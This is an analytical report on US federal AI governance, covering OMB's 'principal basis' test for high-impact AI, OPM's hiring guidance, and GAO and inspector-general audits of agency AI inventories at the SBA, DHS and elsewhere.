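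Several agencies changed their inventories around the April 2026 deadline, and some removed high-impact labels. The timing is suspicious but only weak evidence of evasion. Removing a label also removes the duty to apply the practices or stop using the system, but a deadline also gives officials a reason to review and correct old classifications. A reader would need the agency's written reasons to tell why it removed a label.

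### The dispute over "principal basis"

Wirtschafter called the test "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist at Haverford College who contributed to the Biden administration's AI policies, said it is also hard to apply. High-impact AI often informs a person who makes the final decision, and it can be difficult to tell how much that person relied on it. Friedler suggested it would be easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all.

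Friedler's question would be easier to answer, but it could cover too many programs. A program that transcribes an interview for a benefits officer is part of the process, and perhaps so is one that sorts the officer's email. The 2024 phrase "significantly influence" falls between the two tests. It would cover a risk score but not necessarily the email program.

OMB justifies the narrower category in M-25-21 by stating that safeguards should match the expected risk and that agencies should write "the minimum number of requirements necessary" for trustworthy use. Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, also argued in a White House statement (2025) that agencies were falling behind in adopting AI, "largely due to unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes". He did not say in the statement how much delay the earlier safeguards had caused.

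The cost argument has some force. Each impact assessment must cover the data, costs and likely effects, and it needs an independent reviewer. An agency that assesses every transcription tool will have fewer staff to examine its fraud detection. But this is a better reason to limit the safeguards to AI with serious effects than to use the "principal basis" test, which can exempt such AI because a person also took part in the decision.

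In August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) issued a memo advising agencies on the use of AI in recruitment. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), OPM concluded that AI is generally not high-impact when used to create job announcements, evaluate applicants, review files before an offer or evaluate hiring metrics. OPM's chief information officer, Adam Starr, said the memo was meant to help "overly cautious" agencies.

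OPM argued that an official who independently reviews the data, evaluates the reasoning and adopts the result has supplied a separate justification for the decision. It did not argue that human oversight automatically exempts a tool, which would contradict M-25-21. Quinn Anex-Ries, a policy analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, welcomed the clear instructions but objected to the conclusion about evaluating applicants. Software could summarize and recommend candidates, greatly affecting who gets the job, without being subject to the minimum practices.

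OPM's reasoning is sound for a summary that an official checks against the full application, but not for software that decides which applications the official reads. If 500 people apply for a post and an official reads only the 20 applications that a program ranks highest, the official may judge those 20 independently, but the other 480 people lose their chance because of the ranking alone. It is difficult to see what the principal basis for rejecting them could be, other than the AI.

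Even for the 20, the official's review may be less independent than it looks. M-24-10 required agencies to train operators to resist automation bias, the tendency to favor a computer's suggestion and overlook evidence against it. M-25-21 still requires training but does not mention that bias.

OPM and Anex-Ries agree that a high-impact label does not prohibit agencies from using a tool. An agency could still use the ranking program but would have to test it first, assess its effects, monitor its results and, when appropriate, let rejected applicants ask for a human review.

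## What auditors found when they checked compliance

Auditors have mostly checked whether agencies published the AI inventories required by Executive Order 13960 and filled them in properly. They have rarely tested the listed systems. An agency can publish an inventory and still omit some of its AI or describe some of it wrongly. Even a complete and accurate inventory would not establish that the systems on it meet the order's nine principles.

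### Publication

Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho of Stanford University made an early outside check in December 2022. In *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy*, they looked for evidence that the government had carried out Executive Order 13960, Executive Order 13859 and the AI in Government Act. They used only public records, so they would have counted an inventory as missing if an agency had sent it to OMB but not posted it.

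The auditors found no inventory for 168 of 220 agencies and sub-agencies (76%), but this is a poor measure of non-compliance because the group includes bodies with no known AI to report. A fairer test is limited to 23 large agencies with known AI uses, and the auditors found no inventory for 11 of them (48%).

The researchers also counted 11 of the 45 requirements in the three documents as met, but reported this as 27%. Eleven of 45 is 24%, so either the count or the percentage is wrong. Either way, public records confirmed only about a quarter of what the president and Congress had ordered.

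GAO had better access for its December 2023 audit. It could read the inventories agencies had submitted to OMB, ask for internal plans and question officials. It covered 23 large civilian agencies and tested 18 requirements, six for agencies with government-wide duties and 12 for individual agencies. GAO and the Stanford researchers used different rules to choose agencies, so the two groups of agencies are not directly comparable.

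By September 2023, all 20 agencies that reported using AI had prepared an inventory, and 18 had published one. The other two were the National Science Foundation, which said all its uses were internal, and the U.S. Agency for International Development, which said it had none that it should make public. The Department of Housing and Urban Development and the Small Business Administration reported no AI. GAO accepted this and marked the inventory requirement as not applicable to them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission was exempt.

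### Completeness and accuracy

Only five of the 20 inventories had the required information for every use they listed: those of Education, Justice, the National Science Foundation, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) and the Social Security Administration. GAO called these five comprehensive, which is too generous. It compared entries with the CIO Council's instructions, a method that can reveal blank fields but not systems missing from the inventory.

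The Stanford researchers found, for example, that the Department of Homeland Security's inventory was missing a service run by its Customs and Border Protection (CBP) agency that matches travelers' faces with stored photographs. They could spot the gap only because the service was already public knowledge.

The other 15 inventories had several kinds of error:

- Thirteen agencies left out required information, such as a use's stage of development or the office responsible for it.
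- Nine agencies entered stages that were not on the council's list, affecting 151 entries.
- Nine agencies wrongly included research, which accounted for 277 entries.
- Four agencies listed some uses more than once.
- Two departments, State and Homeland Security, included software that they later decided was not AI. State removed 15 such entries.

Some of these errors matter less than others. The Department of Veterans Affairs listed one use's stage of development as "FDA approved", which broke the format but was still informative. The department also defended its research entries, pointing out that the council's guidance allowed research that led to an agency product. GAO agreed and withdrew that finding. It kept its criticism of how the department reported stages, because the template had a separate column for comments.

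### Consistency with the principles

GAO checked whether each agency had a plan for updating its AI inventory and for fixing or retiring AI that failed the order's consistency review. Of the 20 agencies with AI, ten had such a plan, two had part of one and eight had none. The eight were Commerce, Education, Health and Human Services, Homeland Security, Interior, Treasury, the General Services Administration (GSA) and OPM. GAO did not test whether agencies' AI met the nine principles.

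The two partial plans lacked important elements. NASA's did not explain what the agency would do with AI that failed the review. EPA had written a document, but no one had approved it.

Commerce and Interior told GAO that they had already found their uses of AI consistent with the order. This is a reasonable defense in principle, since the order requires agencies to fix only AI that is inconsistent with it. But Commerce had reported 285 uses, more than any agency except NASA, and GAO gives no sign that it checked the department's conclusion.

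GAO found that ten of the 23 agencies met every requirement that applied to them. Two of the ten, Housing and Urban Development and the Small Business Administration, did so because they had reported no AI. Five of the other eight had errors or gaps in their inventories: Energy, Labor, State, Veterans Affairs and USAID. Only Justice, the National Science Foundation and the Social Security Administration both met every requirement and had an inventory without the defects GAO looked for.

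### The 35 recommendations

GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies. Ten agencies agreed with theirs, three agreed in part and four took no position. The other two, OMB and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), each rejected at least one.

OMB agreed that it still had to give agencies the guidance required by the AI in Government Act. It disagreed with the recommendation to publish a roadmap, arguing that Biden's order had made one unnecessary, and GAO later closed the recommendation.

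GAO's website still listed 31 of the 35 recommendations as open in June 2025. The table groups them by subject.

| Subject | Recommendations | Closed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and complete the inventory | 15 | 0 |
| Plan to fix or retire inconsistent AI | 10 | 0 |
| Plan for regulating AI in industry | 4 | 1 |
| Federal AI workforce (OPM) | 3 | 2 |
| Guidance and roadmap (OMB) | 2 | 1 |
| Tell agencies which duties apply to them (OSTP) | 1 | 0 |

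GAO had not closed any of the 25 recommendations on inventories and consistency plans. In some cases, it had reviewed new evidence and found it insufficient. Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs submitted 2023 inventories that still had gaps. Transportation submitted one that followed the previous year's instructions. EPA said it had carried out its plan but supplied no documents.

However, the latest of these notes dates from August 2024, and many agencies had promised to finish by the end of that year or early in 2025, so the number still open in December 2026 may well be lower.

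OPM made the most progress. In February 2024 it published the overdue list of staff rotation programs, with recommendations for using them to spread AI expertise. It also estimated the number of federal employees who work on AI and the number agencies will need, as the AI in Government Act requires. By May 2024 it had not created or updated an occupational series, the formal job category that agencies use to classify and recruit staff. OPM officials argued that a single category would not suit AI work, which is spread across many occupations. That was a reasonable objection to creating a new category, but the Act also allowed OPM to revise an existing one.

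### The Small Business Administration

The SBA, which guarantees loans and helps small firms win federal contracts, used more AI than it had reported. GAO's *AI in Small Business Contracting*, published in May 2026, disclosed that the agency had adopted a machine learning tool in 2021 to prevent fraud in its pandemic loan programs. The SBA could have listed the tool publicly but did not. Officials explained that they had not asked about AI outside the office of the chief information officer.

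GAO's 2023 audit had therefore counted the SBA as fully compliant while the agency was using AI that it should have reported. GAO would have issued a recommendation if the SBA had submitted an incomplete inventory, but it issued none because the agency reported no AI. Any audit that starts from an agency's own list has this serious weakness.

In 2024 the SBA introduced a central form for offices to report their AI and compiled an internal list of 21 uses. The SBA said on its website that it would publish an inventory by December of that year, but none appeared. Officials could not tell GAO why, or whether they had sent the list to OMB. The staff responsible had left, and no one had recorded the key decisions.

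The Small Business Administration (SBA) paused all its AI in March 2025 while it reviewed its policies. It posted its first inventory on 12 March 2026, about six weeks after OMB's deadline and more than five years after Trump signed the order. The file, which SBA's *AI inventory* page describes as a "full AI use case inventory", contained seven uses, all at an early stage and without end users.

GAO recommended that the SBA write policies for its inventory, assign people to the work and record their decisions. The SBA agreed. That same month, the House Small Business Committee advanced a bill that would require the agency to report on its AI every year.

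In an advisory published on 28 September 2026, the SBA's inspector general found that the agency had not finished its AI strategy, written a policy on generative AI or convened its AI governance board (Bracken, 2026, *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*). The SBA also had no process for identifying high-impact uses of AI.

The inspector general focused particularly on a pilot to detect fraud in pandemic loans, which does not appear in the inventory. In January 2026, the SBA had signed a $300,000 contract with Palantir, a data analysis company, for a fraud prevention pilot. If this is the same project, managers could argue that it began too late for the 2025 inventory, but that argument is not very strong because the order also covers planned uses.

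The managers also told the inspector general that the pilot was not high-impact, even though it could flag loans as fraudulent. The inspector general disagreed. Under OMB's "principal basis" test, the managers' position is defensible if an investigator examines the loan file independently before anyone acts on a flag, but not if a flag alone is enough to suspend a borrower.

The consequences for borrowers can be severe. *SBA Widens Palantir Deployment to Hunt Pandemic Loan Fraud* (Smith, 2026) reported in July that the SBA had suspended more than 150,000 borrowers linked to $10 billion in suspected fraud. Those figures do not show how many of the suspensions began with an AI flag. An impact assessment would have to address such questions, but the SBA does not have to write one if the pilot is not high-impact.

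The SBA accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations, including one to develop a better process for identifying high-impact uses. Bracken does not report that the agency agreed to reclassify the pilot.

### The Department of Homeland Security

GAO came closest to testing a system against the order's principles in a separate February 2024 review of the Department of Homeland Security. The department's inventory listed two uses of AI for cybersecurity, but officials told GAO that one was not AI. GAO assessed the other, a tool that detects personal information in reports about cyber threats, against 11 practices from its own accountability framework. The department had fully adopted four and partly adopted five. It had not documented where the tool's data came from or assessed whether the data were reliable.

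The framework overlaps with the nine principles but is not identical to them. An agency that cannot identify the source of a system's data will struggle to show that the system is traceable, as the sixth principle requires. Auditors could not have found this problem from the inventory entry alone.

In February 2026, GAO found that DHS's January AI inventory contained the required information, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). This is progress, since GAO had asked for it in 2023.

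An inventory can have every field filled in and still omit some AI uses. An earlier audit by the department's inspector general found 66 uses on the internal inventory that officials had left out of public reporting without a formal justification. Some may have qualified for an exemption, but an auditor cannot tell without a written reason.

The entries that do appear can also be uninformative. Mobile Fortify is an app that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses to check people's identities from their faces, fingerprints or documents. The Department of Homeland Security lists it as deployed and high-impact. ICE states that it does not own, train, test or evaluate the matching models, which Customs and Border Protection operates. ICE answered a question about monitoring for harm to privacy and civil rights by saying it had established "sufficient monitoring protocols", but it gave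 no results or error rate.

That answer fills the field, but it doesn't help someone the app has misidentified judge how often this happens. In *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, published in the online journal Just Security, Rachel Levinson-Waldman and Eoghan Stafford (2026) similarly argued that the public cannot assess the risks of particular systems from the inventory. They also accused the department and ICE of falling short of the Trump administration's own minimal transparency standards.

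GAO checked whether the information was present, not whether it was useful, so its finding is compatible with the broader criticism. The finding is harder to reconcile with the claim that the department broke the administration's standards. The discrepancy may be partly because the standards cover more than the inventory's fields and the department updated the inventory in June, after GAO's review.

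How the department classifies its tools is also disputed. It lists several that were presumed high-impact but that it determined were not. One is ELITE, which extracts addresses from warrants and criminal records for immigration officers. Another is a surveillance tower that detects people near the border. The department's reason for the tower is that the AI "merely alerts" agents to an object.

Froude (2026) rejects this reasoning in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*. She argues that border agents cannot watch the whole border themselves, so the alerts determine where they go. Her argument is strong for the tower, since an agent cannot independently check a stretch of desert where the system raised no alert. It is weaker for ELITE, because an officer can compare an extracted address with the warrant it came from. Froude also goes too far in writing that the department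 has declined to classify its AI immigration enforcement tools as high-impact, since Mobile Fortify is listed as high-impact.

The Department of Homeland Security revised its internal AI policy in October 2026. *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that the department's chief AI officer can now waive any requirement in the policy, including its bans on certain uses. A department's own policy cannot cancel duties imposed by the president or OMB, but the department's additional safeguards are no longer certain to apply.

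### Why agencies fell short

Agencies often blamed unclear instructions, and the evidence supports that explanation for the errors in their inventories. The Department of Veterans Affairs invented its own stages of development because none of the choices fit and there was no "other" option. The State Department included research projects because it expected them to go into use. OSTP had designated 14 agencies to carry out duties under Executive Order 13859 but kept no record of telling them, and some did not know whether they were on the list. GAO concluded that the lack of guidance had contributed to the failures.

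Unclear instructions are a weaker explanation for the missing consistency plans. GSA told GAO that it was waiting for a new executive order and OMB's memorandum, but ten other agencies had written plans without them. Education, Treasury, Health and Human Services and OPM said they were working on their plans or intended to, when they were already more than a year past the deadline.

Lack of money may explain why some agencies had no consistency plan, since the order came with no funding, but there is little direct evidence for this. None of the eight agencies without a plan gave cost as a reason. Interior cited limited resources, but for a different duty, its plan for regulating AI in industry. Larger agencies were not necessarily better prepared, since the National Science Foundation had a consistency plan and the larger Treasury did not. Large departments may have more systems to review,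 but two of them, Energy and Veterans Affairs, had plans.

Lawrence, Cui and Ho called for both more resources and stronger senior leadership. The later audits give more support to the call for leadership. OMB was years late with its guidance, and nobody at the SBA had clear responsibility for the inventory. The SBA did lose staff, which is partly a resource problem, but it already had a list of 21 uses in 2024 and needed someone to publish it. Its managers had chosen other priorities, telling the inspector general that they had concentrated on computer infrastructure and cloud services over the previous year.

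These explanations fit Homeland Security's record less well. The department had enough staff to maintain an internal inventory, but it left 66 of the uses listed there out of its public reporting. Clearer instructions or a larger budget would not necessarily have changed that. OMB or Congress would have to ask the department to justify each omission.
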